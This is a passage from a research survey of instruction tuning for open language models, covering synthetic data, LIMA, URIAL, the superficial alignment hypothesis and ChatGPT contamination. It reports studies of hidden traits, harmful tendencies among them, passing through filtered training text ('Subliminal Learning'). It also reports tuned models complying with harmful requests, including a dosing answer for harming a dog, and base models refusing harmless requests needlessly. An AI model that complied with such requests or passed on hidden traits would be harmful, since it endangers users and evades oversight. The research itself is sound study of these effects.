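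Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $|y|$ is the reply's length in tokens. Lambert and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 0.1 per token and lowers that of the rejected reply by the same amount, the bracket becomes 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Dividing by length reduces the advantage of long replies.

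Olmo 3's developers found an even cheaper way to make pairs. They took the chosen reply from Qwen3 32B, an open model, and the rejected one from a version with only 0.6 billion parameters, so nobody had to compare the two. The larger model's replies had become too weak to be worth imitating, and tuning a development model on them lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it instead to prefer those replies to the small model's raised the score to 72.9.

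### Which explanations hold up?

Synthetic datasets could grow so large because they were cheap to produce. In the 2026 comparison of equal budgets, a human preference label cost $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise links the success of synthetic data in tuning to tasks where human annotation is expensive or slow. *NeMo Data Designer* describes a case in which the Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.

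Synthetic data was already cheap in March 2023, when the Alpaca team paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples, so price alone doesn't explain why the share of human-written data kept falling for another two years.

The kind of examples developers wanted better explains the move to synthetic data. About 36% of Tülu 3's examples are mathematics and another 15% are programming. When the mathematics was left out of instruction tuning, the smaller Tülu 3 model scored 64.1 instead of 76.2 on grade-school problems and 23.5 instead of 31.5 on harder ones. Olmo 3 Instruct adds 227,579 examples of using tools such as web search. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers generated solutions with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, which a volunteer would be unlikely to write for one problem. The Tülu 3 tests show that developers needed mathematics examples, but not that models write them better than people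 do, because the tests didn't compare equal numbers of model-written and human-written solutions.

Model judges' bias toward model-written text is a weaker explanation, at least for Tülu 3. AlpacaEval, which uses such a judge, is one of twelve scores in the project's average. When Lambert and colleagues removed the persona-based examples, the AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 12.4 to 13.5, but the score on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies obey exact instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. They kept the persona data, so they can't have been choosing data only to raise the judge's scores.

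Judges have more influence over preference data because they choose which reply wins. Lambert and colleagues regenerated both the replies and the ratings in several existing preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, which contains human ratings. Models trained on the new versions had higher average scores. The newer replies may have contributed as much to this as the change of judge.

Judges' preference for long replies affected the data, but Olmo 3's developers treated this as a fault. They had noticed that larger models write longer replies, so a model trained on their preference pairs learns to be wordy. In the chat portion of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, they therefore kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Benchmark scores dropped somewhat at that stage, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the more concise model. Synthetic text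 can also be inconsistent. Apertus's developers looked for made-up facts, incoherent replies and repetitive patterns when deciding which datasets to reject.

By 2024, anyone could download strong models with open weights, and some came with terms that let developers train on their output. Developers who cared about licenses could therefore have a model write their data without breaching the clause in OpenAI's terms that had led Databricks to have its own employees write its data. Nvidia generated its synthetic prompts with Mixtral, which it chose partly for its permissive license, and Nvidia's own license for Nemotron-4 allows others to use that model's output. Apertus's developers refused datasets with non-commercial, share-alike or unclear licenses, but took replies for preference training from Llama and Qwen models. Ma and colleagues used an open model to generate new replies to real users'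 requests, partly so that they could release the result under a permissive license.

Ai2 used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Tülu 3, and newer OpenAI models for Olmo 3, rather than waiting for open models. Lambert and colleagues did reject ShareGPT's collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the users had never agreed to let anyone train on them. They could also have replaced GPT-4o as a judge with the open Llama 3.1 405B with little loss in performance. In a test with 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and those trained on Llama's averaged 57.2.

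Open developers were short of the right kinds of human-written examples, even though many examples were available. Volunteer fatigue explains why OpenAssistant, which closed in October 2023, never published a third release, but not why developers used so little of what volunteers had already written. The OpenAssistant data in Tülu 3 came from a pool of 88,838 messages, exactly the size of the first release's cleaned export, although the second release was about 50% larger. Aya's volunteers had meanwhile finished a collection of more than 200,000 pairs.

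### What people still supply

People still write many of the requests. The largest source of chat prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which supplies 302,406 examples, or 14% of the total. Leaving WildChat out of Tülu 3 lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5 and most other scores slightly. Nvidia found that real users' prompts were also harder than synthetic ones, since Mixtral's replies to them received lower helpfulness ratings.

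Developers could also use a small set of human ratings to assess a large amount of synthetic data. Nvidia trained its reward model on the roughly 10,000 examples in HelpSteer2, which people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model could then filter and rank any number of synthetic replies.

LAION wrote its rules for the volunteers who produced OpenAssistant's replies, while Apertus's developers later gave theirs to a model. Their Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles, including one that calls for refusing harmful requests. For 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects, they used Qwen3-32B to score each reply from 1 to 9 for compliance with the charter. They also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the articles. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed with each article. That is strong support for the principles, but people who agree that an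 assistant should prevent harm may still disagree about a particular reply.

Classifying the prompts also required people. Volunteers labeled 800 prompts to test the model that picked out controversial ones. The model's labels matched theirs 73% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts.

Recent recipes also include a lot of safety data. In Tülu 3 it makes up about 12% of the examples, and GPT-4o wrote many of the replies. Without this data, the smaller model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. Tülu 3 and its successors are therefore not examples of generic tuning.

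### Licenses and languages

Licenses can keep developers from using even human-written data. Apertus's developers excluded No Robots prompts from their preference data because of the license, and their rule against share-alike licenses would also exclude Dolly. OpenAssistant and Aya have the permissive Apache license, which may be one reason they have lasted. Strict license rules can also lower a model's performance. When the Apertus team removed data with unsuitable licenses from Tülu 3's mixture, the average score of a model trained on the mixture fell from 0.443 to 0.417.

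The case for human writing is stronger in languages that models know poorly. Aya accounts for most of the human-written examples in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct. Adding it to a trial mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct raised the average score on mainly English tests only from 29.0 to 29.1, but its value lies in languages those tests don't cover. Synthetic text can make up for a shortage of text in such languages. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model whose Korean training data was 68.73% synthetic. The model's developers asked whether such text carries over the source model's cultural biases and loses the nuances of Korean.

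The Apertus team built a dataset of 46,923 examples for Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. It includes dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling six written varieties apart. It is one of the few new collections of 2025 based on human writing, but it is used to train models in translation more than conversation. Neither Apertus nor Olmo 3 includes a new set of human-written conversations on the scale of OpenAssistant.

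### Assistant replies before instruction tuning

Developers now also add instruction data before instruction tuning begins. Nvidia included a small number of question-and-answer examples in the last phase of Nemotron-4's pretraining. Olmo 3's developers added instructions and written-out reasoning to a late phase of base-model training, which raised a trial base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7.

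*It's All Training* (2026) goes further, describing a small model trained from the start on synthetic text. The text already contains instructions and answers, so the model learns to follow instructions without a separate tuning stage. Two models of the same size trained on web documents and Wikipedia couldn't give valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers tuned them on about 140,000 examples. Even then, they scored 16 to 17 points lower on those questions than the synthetic-text model.

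A recent base model may therefore have seen many assistant replies before anyone tunes it. If it becomes a good assistant after tuning on a few human-written demonstrations, those demonstrations may explain less of the result than they would have with LLaMA or Pythia in 2023.

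## How few human-written examples turn a base model into an assistant?

About a thousand carefully chosen examples are enough for everyday requests if the base model is strong. In later experiments, base models began to answer questions after seeing three examples in a prompt, or after training on only poems. But ordinary examples did little to teach models to decline harmful requests, and the methods that worked best addressed harm directly.

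### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 requests with replies, and used no preference rankings or reinforcement learning. Most of the replies came from websites, where people had written them for other people:

| Source | Examples | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
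| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, stories written to a prompt | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an academic collection | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The team took only top Stack Exchange answers that scored at least 10 and ran between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. They dropped answers that used the first person or referred to other answers, so the rest already read somewhat like an assistant's. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because readers there upvote jokes.

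The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves, keeping to one tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it. The thousand examples also include 13 toxic or malicious requests, with replies that decline all or part of the request and explain why. LIMA is therefore not quite generic tuning, because someone wrote those 13 replies for safety.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so they are higher than LIMA's win rates. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

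The test somewhat favored LIMA. Members of the team had written 230 of the 300 prompts, and although they hadn't written the training examples, they had talked to the people who did. Crowdworkers can also mistake an assistant's style for substance, as Gudibande and colleagues found. But when the researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they judged that 44 did what the prompt asked and 25 were excellent. They also judged 16 of 20 answers acceptable on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

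More data of the same kind didn't help. Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA model on samples of Stack Exchange answers, and ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness stayed flat even when the sample grew 16-fold. Removing the quality filters lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

The team had collected the thousand examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because the model only has to learn which of its many ways of writing people want. The team took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

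### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning adds only a format, a base model should already predict most of the same words as its tuned version. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, write a reply by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, then checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions.

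Over 1,000 requests, the base model's first choice of token matched the tuned model's 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. In one reply, the base model would also have named the chihuahua and given the breed's weight and length. The two models differed mostly on words that set the tone or structure, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and on words used to refuse, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They differed most near the start of a reply.

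These percentages understate the effect of tuning because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had started. On its own, it might have gone wrong at the first word. A few different tokens can also determine the rest of a reply, for example when it opens with "Sorry" instead of "Sure".

Lin and colleagues then left the base model's parameters unchanged and put the format in the prompt. Their method, URIAL, places a general description of a good assistant and three fixed examples before every request, which together take up about 1,000 tokens. One example lists sources of renewable energy, and another advises a detective on getting a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive.

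GPT-4 graded helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's score from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the 4.10 of Meta's chat version. It raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 3.70 to 4.72, compared with 4.50 for the chat version.

The result didn't hold up as well elsewhere. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench, whose questions have two parts. On the first part, URIAL came close to the official tuned versions but matched or beat them only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, two models that Lin and colleagues had used. On the second part it was clearly worse, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

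### Replies without requests

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took LIMA's examples, including 30 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had added later, and deleted every request. They trained a model on the replies alone, each preceded by an empty user turn, so nothing in its training showed that a reply should relate to a request. The model still usually answered real requests afterward.

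The table shows how often each model won against the same base model tuned on LIMA in the normal way, and it includes several stranger kinds of training:

| Training | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's replies without the requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school math problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
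| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Base models can evidently match replies to requests before any tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right reply to an instruction than to a reply written for a different instruction. It did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. An untuned model still seldom writes the right reply, because it assigns an even higher probability to text that isn't a reply.

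The results from the narrow datasets are harder to explain. The model trained on poems answered a question about US states in ordinary prose, though poems don't show what a good answer to such a question looks like. The model trained on math did too, but it tended to end its answers with four hash marks and a number, as the math solutions did. Only the model trained on chess data failed, replying to almost everything with a chess game.

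To see how small a change would do, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and trained nothing. The rules make the end of the reply steadily more likely, penalize tokens already used, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words. The probability of the next word $w$ after the text $x$ is then

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

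where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.60 and "Kickball" 0.10 as the first word of an answer about kickball. If the rules take four points off "I", its probability shrinks by a factor of about 55 relative to other words, and "Kickball" becomes roughly nine times as likely as "I". With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on math or poems. Dropping any one of them cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

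A win rate near 24% still means losing most comparisons to a small model tuned on a thousand examples, and many of the answers were poor. These experiments show that it takes very little to make a base model try to answer, though making it answer well takes more.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated the experiment of training on replies alone, using newer base models and three datasets, including Dolly. Averaged over the datasets, people found 90% of the answers from Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% of those from the two-billion-parameter version. But leaving out the requests made Llama-3.1-8B worse at handling prompts with several specific requirements. It met 69% of the requirements after training on Alpaca's replies alone, compared with 77% after training on requests and replies together.

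### What a thousand examples leave out

LIMA had trouble with longer conversations, which its thousand examples did not include. In six of ten test chats, it stopped following the user's prompts within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the examples and tuned LLaMA again. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They took this as further support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly have taught a new ability. But the case shows that someone has to notice each missing format and write examples of it.

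Reasoning is a more serious problem. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand math problems with solutions. The LIMA model got 14.7% of new math problems right, and the math model got 46.5%. When GPT-4o was asked which answers were better, it still preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the math model's in 0.24%. GPT-4o was a better judge on questions that require combining several facts, where it preferred the more accurate model 57% to 20%.

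They also tuned several base models on growing amounts of data for math, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following, the last partly with Dolly's records. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%. The trend was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers on math and multi-step questions by type. They found that 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added, up to the full dataset. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

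This contradicts LIMA's flat curve less than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of open-ended answers, where format matters a lot, while Raghavendra and colleagues counted correct solutions.

### Measuring how much a model has to be told

Part of the dispute comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which doesn't define "knowledge" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both with a quantity. They ask for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the base model:

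$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The program $P$ may contain a prompt, a set of compressed training examples or a small change to the parameters, so we can compare LIMA's approach and URIAL's on the same scale. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit.

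A 545-byte program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on grade-school math from less than 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and still longer programs hardly helped. These results are consistent with both sides, since most of the improvement takes very little information and the last few points may take a great deal. Following exact instructions needed longer programs, with the best scores requiring a little over a megabyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used base models from the end of the first phase of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers mixed in instruction data.

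Fine-tuning seems to play a similar role when reinforcement learning follows it. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a little tuning on the form of an answer was enough to prepare a one-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, and its reasoning improved during that training.

Even two tokens can be enough if pretraining has taught the base model what usually follows them. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that starting each answer with a blank line and the word "Okay" raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 42% to 78% on a set of math problems. Reinforcement learning had brought the same model to 75%. In a late phase of the model's pretraining, "Okay" opens 83% of the model-written reasoning examples. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data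 and repeated the phase, the accuracy of answers beginning with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. "Okay" still worked afterward, perhaps because it had already helped before that phase. Different openings also made base models refuse or comply with harmful requests, and these effects were also consistent with different types of training text.

### Is declining harm just as cheap?

Together, these experiments are good evidence that it is easy to make a base model willing to help. Almost any training that gets the model to produce replies is enough, and so is a good prompt. But most of the experiments didn't test harmful requests, and those that did had different results.

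Zhou and colleagues tried LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its replies safe. Only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent got a safe reply. LIMA told a user who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship that this was unethical. When another user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbor's dog, it began "I have used Benadryl" and gave dosing guidelines. The team did not test a version without the 13 refusals in the training data, so we can't tell how much they contributed. They make up 1.3% of the data, while *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues, reports that about 5% is often enough.

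A harder test went worse. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, compared several versions of Llama 2 on AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and on grade-school math:

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful replies, 7B | Harmful replies, 13B | Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 66% | 80% | 3.7% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 82% | 5.8% |
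| Untuned, with the URIAL prompt | 7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Untuned, with a retrained final layer | 0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

LIMA's examples made the smaller model more harmful than it was without tuning, and the larger one no safer. The most likely reason is that an untuned model often fails to give a usable answer to any request, and tuning made it better at answering harmful requests as well as others. LIMA may have done better in its creators' own test because its base model was much larger and the prompts were milder.

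The last three rows show that refusing is also mostly a matter of style, in the sense that a shallow change to the model can produce it. For the retrained version, the researchers trained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into word probabilities, to imitate Meta's chat model. This removed all the harmful replies but recovered only about half of the gain in math. However, the layer learned to refuse from a chat model that had been through extensive safety training, and the questions used to train the layer included 421 from AdvBench.

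Lin and colleagues' results separate the two halves of cooperative behavior most clearly. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B, with safety graded by ChatGPT on 200 harmful or provocative requests:

| Method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Fixed examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Similar examples retrieved from 800,000 | 3.98 | 2.17 |
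| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

With retrieved examples, the base model was almost as helpful as the chat version but far less safe. URIAL closed both gaps, but its description of the assistant requires harmlessness and allows refusals, and one of its three examples deals with torture. The version with eight examples includes a second one about safety. With only the renewable energy example, the 70-billion-parameter model still scored 4.88 for safety, so the written description must have contributed much of that safety.

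A base model can also learn which requests to refuse from examples of refusals alone. An and colleagues added refusals to their training data, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models then refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on complete pairs of requests and responses.

Some base models refuse even without that. In the post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base versions of several models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Newer base models may have picked this up from ChatGPT's replies in their pretraining data. The pretraining text matters either way. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an ordinary base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, while one whose developers had built safety into pretraining completed 11%.

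Pythia-12B, the older base model behind Dolly 2.0, refused only 13% of harmful requests, according to an author's comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*. When its prompt described an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent and the model often wrote nonsense. Guanaco's prompt used the same phrase, but Guanaco still gave unsafe answers to about half of the malicious instructions in Bianchi and colleagues' test. Tuning on helpful replies may weaken a base model's own tendency to refuse, but the two models and tests differ too much for a firm conclusion.

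Hewitt and colleagues' rules point to one way this could happen. They lowered the probability of "I", "We" and "should" because Llama-2-7B had been using them to refuse requests for no good reason. The rule applies at every word, whatever the user has asked, so it would also discourage a refusal that begins with "I" when the request is dangerous. They didn't measure this effect, but they advise anyone who tunes a model for a single task to test its safety as thoroughly as a general chatbot's.

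## How much of the assistant behavior could still have come from ChatGPT?

Some of the assistant behavior could have come from ChatGPT, but the amount varies widely between models. Several OpenAssistant models were openly trained on ChatGPT's replies. Models trained only on volunteers' or employees' writing could have picked up its behavior from pasted replies or from rules that imitated OpenAI's assistants. The base models of early 2023 had probably picked up very little, because almost all their training text predated ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

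### Replies that volunteers pasted in

LAION told volunteers in its guidelines not to copy and paste text from other sources "without editing", and added in bold that this included ChatGPT. Read literally, the rule allowed a volunteer to get a reply from ChatGPT, change a few sentences and submit it. Kilcher and colleagues report that the project banned users it caught posting ChatGPT's replies and deleted their contributions.

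The team also searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT, including "knowledge cutoff after September 2021" and "as a large language model". ChatGPT used such phrases mostly when it declined a request or warned about its limits, so the search would catch refusals and disclaimers more often than ordinary answers such as recipes. If any ChatGPT text remained in the data, a model trained on it is more likely to have learned ChatGPT's tone and layout than its refusals.

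Kilcher and colleagues hoped votes would also help remove generic, possibly machine-written replies. But in the project's preference study, voters chose GPT-3.5's answer over that of the project's model about two to one when both answered, so volunteers may just as well have upvoted replies pasted from ChatGPT. The team conceded that its measures "cannot remove all ChatGPT-generated content".

The first conversation tree in the exported data contains a reply that was likely copied from ChatGPT. A user asks how regulators could protect workers from a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. One of the three replies begins "Yes, that's correct" and explains why it is convenient to keep two pieces of code in the same file. Nobody in the conversation had asked about code, so the volunteer evidently pasted the text from somewhere else, and in February 2023 the most likely source was a chat with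 ChatGPT. Reviewers marked the reply as failing the task and it came last in the ranking, but it still passed review and stayed in the file.

Another reply to the same question is a numbered list of policies, each with a short label and a colon. Either ChatGPT or an economics student could have written it. The reply about code stands out only because it is in the wrong conversation.

Kilcher and colleagues do not estimate how much ChatGPT text remained. If one assistant reply in 20 came from ChatGPT and was twice as long as the others, those replies would supply about 9.5% of the tokens in the training loss. If each reply also competed with one other and rankers preferred ChatGPT's text two to one, it would make up 6.6% of the top-ranked replies and about 12% of their tokens. Selecting the best replies, as Guanaco's developers did, could therefore slightly increase ChatGPT's share of the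 training data.

Dolly probably contains less pasted text. Databricks prohibited generative AI, with no exception for edited text. The employees' replies are also short, and some of their mistakes, such as listing "snack" among the reptiles, don't look like ChatGPT's. A dataset full of ChatGPT's replies should have done better in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where Dolly came far behind ShareGPT. This evidence doesn't rule out a few hundred pasted summaries, which would look much like the rest.

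### How often do paid writers use a model?

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke logs, which showed who had pasted text, and on a classifier trained to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's.

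A follow-up by Veselovsky and a larger team, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), tested ways to discourage crowd workers from using language models. About 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, reduced that share by about half.

These percentages don't transfer directly to OpenAssistant or Dolly. The workers earned more per hour if they finished faster, and models are good at summarizing. OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, and many had joined because they wanted an alternative to ChatGPT. But they earned points for assistant replies, and the progress bar encouraged long ones, so they still had an incentive to paste model output. A few people also wrote a large part of the data, so one prolific volunteer who pasted could have affected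 it more than a hundred occasional contributors who did the same.

The paid writers of No Robots are harder to assess. They worked later in 2023, when more people were using chatbots, and Hugging Face didn't document how it supervised them. OpenAI's contractors wrote the InstructGPT demonstrations before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT could not have influenced them, and in this respect OpenAI's data was cleaner than that of the open projects.

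### The messages labeled synthetic

Apart from pasted text, OpenAssistant labeled 8,576 messages as synthetic, about 5% of its first release. If all of them were assistant replies, they would make up 12% of the 69,614 assistant replies in that release. The data format allowed a machine to write either side of a conversation, and each message has a field for the name of any model that wrote it.

The only example of a synthetic message on OpenAssistant's dataset card lists the model name as "oasst-sft-0_3000", which suggests that the message came from one of the project's own first tuned models, saved after 3,000 training steps. The card doesn't state whether the other synthetic messages came from the same model.

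These messages were unlikely to influence models built by other groups, because the synthetic label appears to be set to "false" for every message in the cleaned export, which OpenAssistant recommends for instruction tuning. OpenAssistant may have trained its own models on some of them, since the training file for its fourth Pythia version has "synth" in its name. The label doesn't help find text copied from ChatGPT, because a reply that a volunteer secretly pasted in is marked "false", just like one written by hand.

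### Could harmless text carry hidden traits?

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that training text can pass on a model's traits without showing them, an exception to the reasoning that a pasted explanation of photosynthesis teaches no refusals because it contains none. The researchers told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any output that wasn't just numbers, and tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before the tuning and more than 60% of the time after it. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

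A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on some text. With squared error as the loss, its own change is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

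Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $J$ describes how the outputs on that text respond to small changes in the parameters. The product on the right can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If that change included a preference for owls, training on the teacher's numbers can pass some of it to the student.

The argument applies only if the teacher and student models share a starting point. The same parameter does different things in two unrelated models, so training a student on an unrelated teacher's outputs doesn't particularly push it toward the teacher's hidden traits. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

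Models trained on pasted ChatGPT text could have learned its visible features, such as courtesy, numbered lists and the occasional refusal. They are unlikely to have picked up hidden traits from it, because ChatGPT came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, while the open models came from LLaMA, Pythia and Falcon. Synthetic messages from OpenAssistant's early model could have passed hidden traits to a later version if both used the same base model, but those traits would have been OpenAssistant's own.

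### Which released models had no distilled data?

These are the main models built on the volunteers' or employees' writing that have a documented training mixture:

| Model | Base model | Instruction data | Distilled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant SFT-1 | Pythia-12B | About 22,000 volunteer demonstrations | None listed |
| OpenAssistant SFT-4 | Pythia-12B, already tuned once | Volunteers' conversations and Alpaca | Yes, in both rounds of tuning |
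| OpenAssistant "sft-mix" | Falcon-40B | Volunteers' conversations, Dolly, Vicuna, Code Alpaca and others | Yes, about 30% of examples |
| OpenAssistant "sft-top1" | Falcon-40B | Top-ranked volunteer conversations | None listed |
| Guanaco | LLaMA | Top-ranked volunteer conversations | None |
| Dolly 2.0 | Pythia | Databricks employees' records | None |

The LLaMA models that Wang and colleagues tuned on OpenAssistant's or Dolly's data alone also belong with the models trained without ChatGPT's output. Like the others in that group, they are free of it only to the extent that the volunteers and employees wrote their contributions without using ChatGPT.

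According to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant SFT-1 12B Model*, the project's first model learned from demonstrations that volunteers wrote before 7 March 2023. The one answer printed in the model card, about the history of the word "meme", is a tidy, neutral paragraph of the kind an assistant would write, but it dates Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* to the 1990s instead of 1976. OpenAssistant warned that the model would "fail horribly" at math and coding.

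This description should be read with some caution. Open-Assistant also credits "human demonstrations" in the summary on the fourth version's card, but further down it lists Alpaca among the training data. The first version's card has no such list, so we have only its summary to go on. The models in the preference study and Chatbot Arena also fit the fourth version rather than the first, so their ratings are little evidence of how good OpenAssistant's cleanest Pythia model was.

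The fourth version's first round of tuning also included a tenth of ProsocialDialog, a collection made to teach chatbots how to respond to unethical or dangerous remarks. Because this is safety data, the model would not be an example of generic tuning even without its distilled data. ProsocialDialog may have contributed to the good result that TrustLLM reported for "Oasst-12b" on disparaging questions.

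Some distilled data also contained phrases the team was deleting from volunteers' messages. In its documentation for another preliminary model, OpenAssistant counts more than 1,800 entries with "as a language model" in the model's GPT4All data. The team added a filter only after training that model. The fourth version's first round of tuning came earlier and also used GPT4All, so it probably included such entries.

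The distilled share of the Falcon "sft-mix" model's training data is larger than the number of examples suggests. OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT MIX Model* lists fewer Vicuna conversations than volunteers' threads, but the ChatGPT replies in those conversations are longer. Based on the average lengths that Wang and colleagues measured, ChatGPT would have supplied roughly as much reply text as the volunteers.

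"sft-top1" is the better comparison. According to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model*, the team trained Falcon-40B directly on the volunteers' top-ranked demonstrations for about seven and a half passes. Both Falcon models started from the same base model, and the model judge rated "sft-top1" higher, so that rating didn't depend on adding ChatGPT's conversations.

### Imitating ChatGPT by hand

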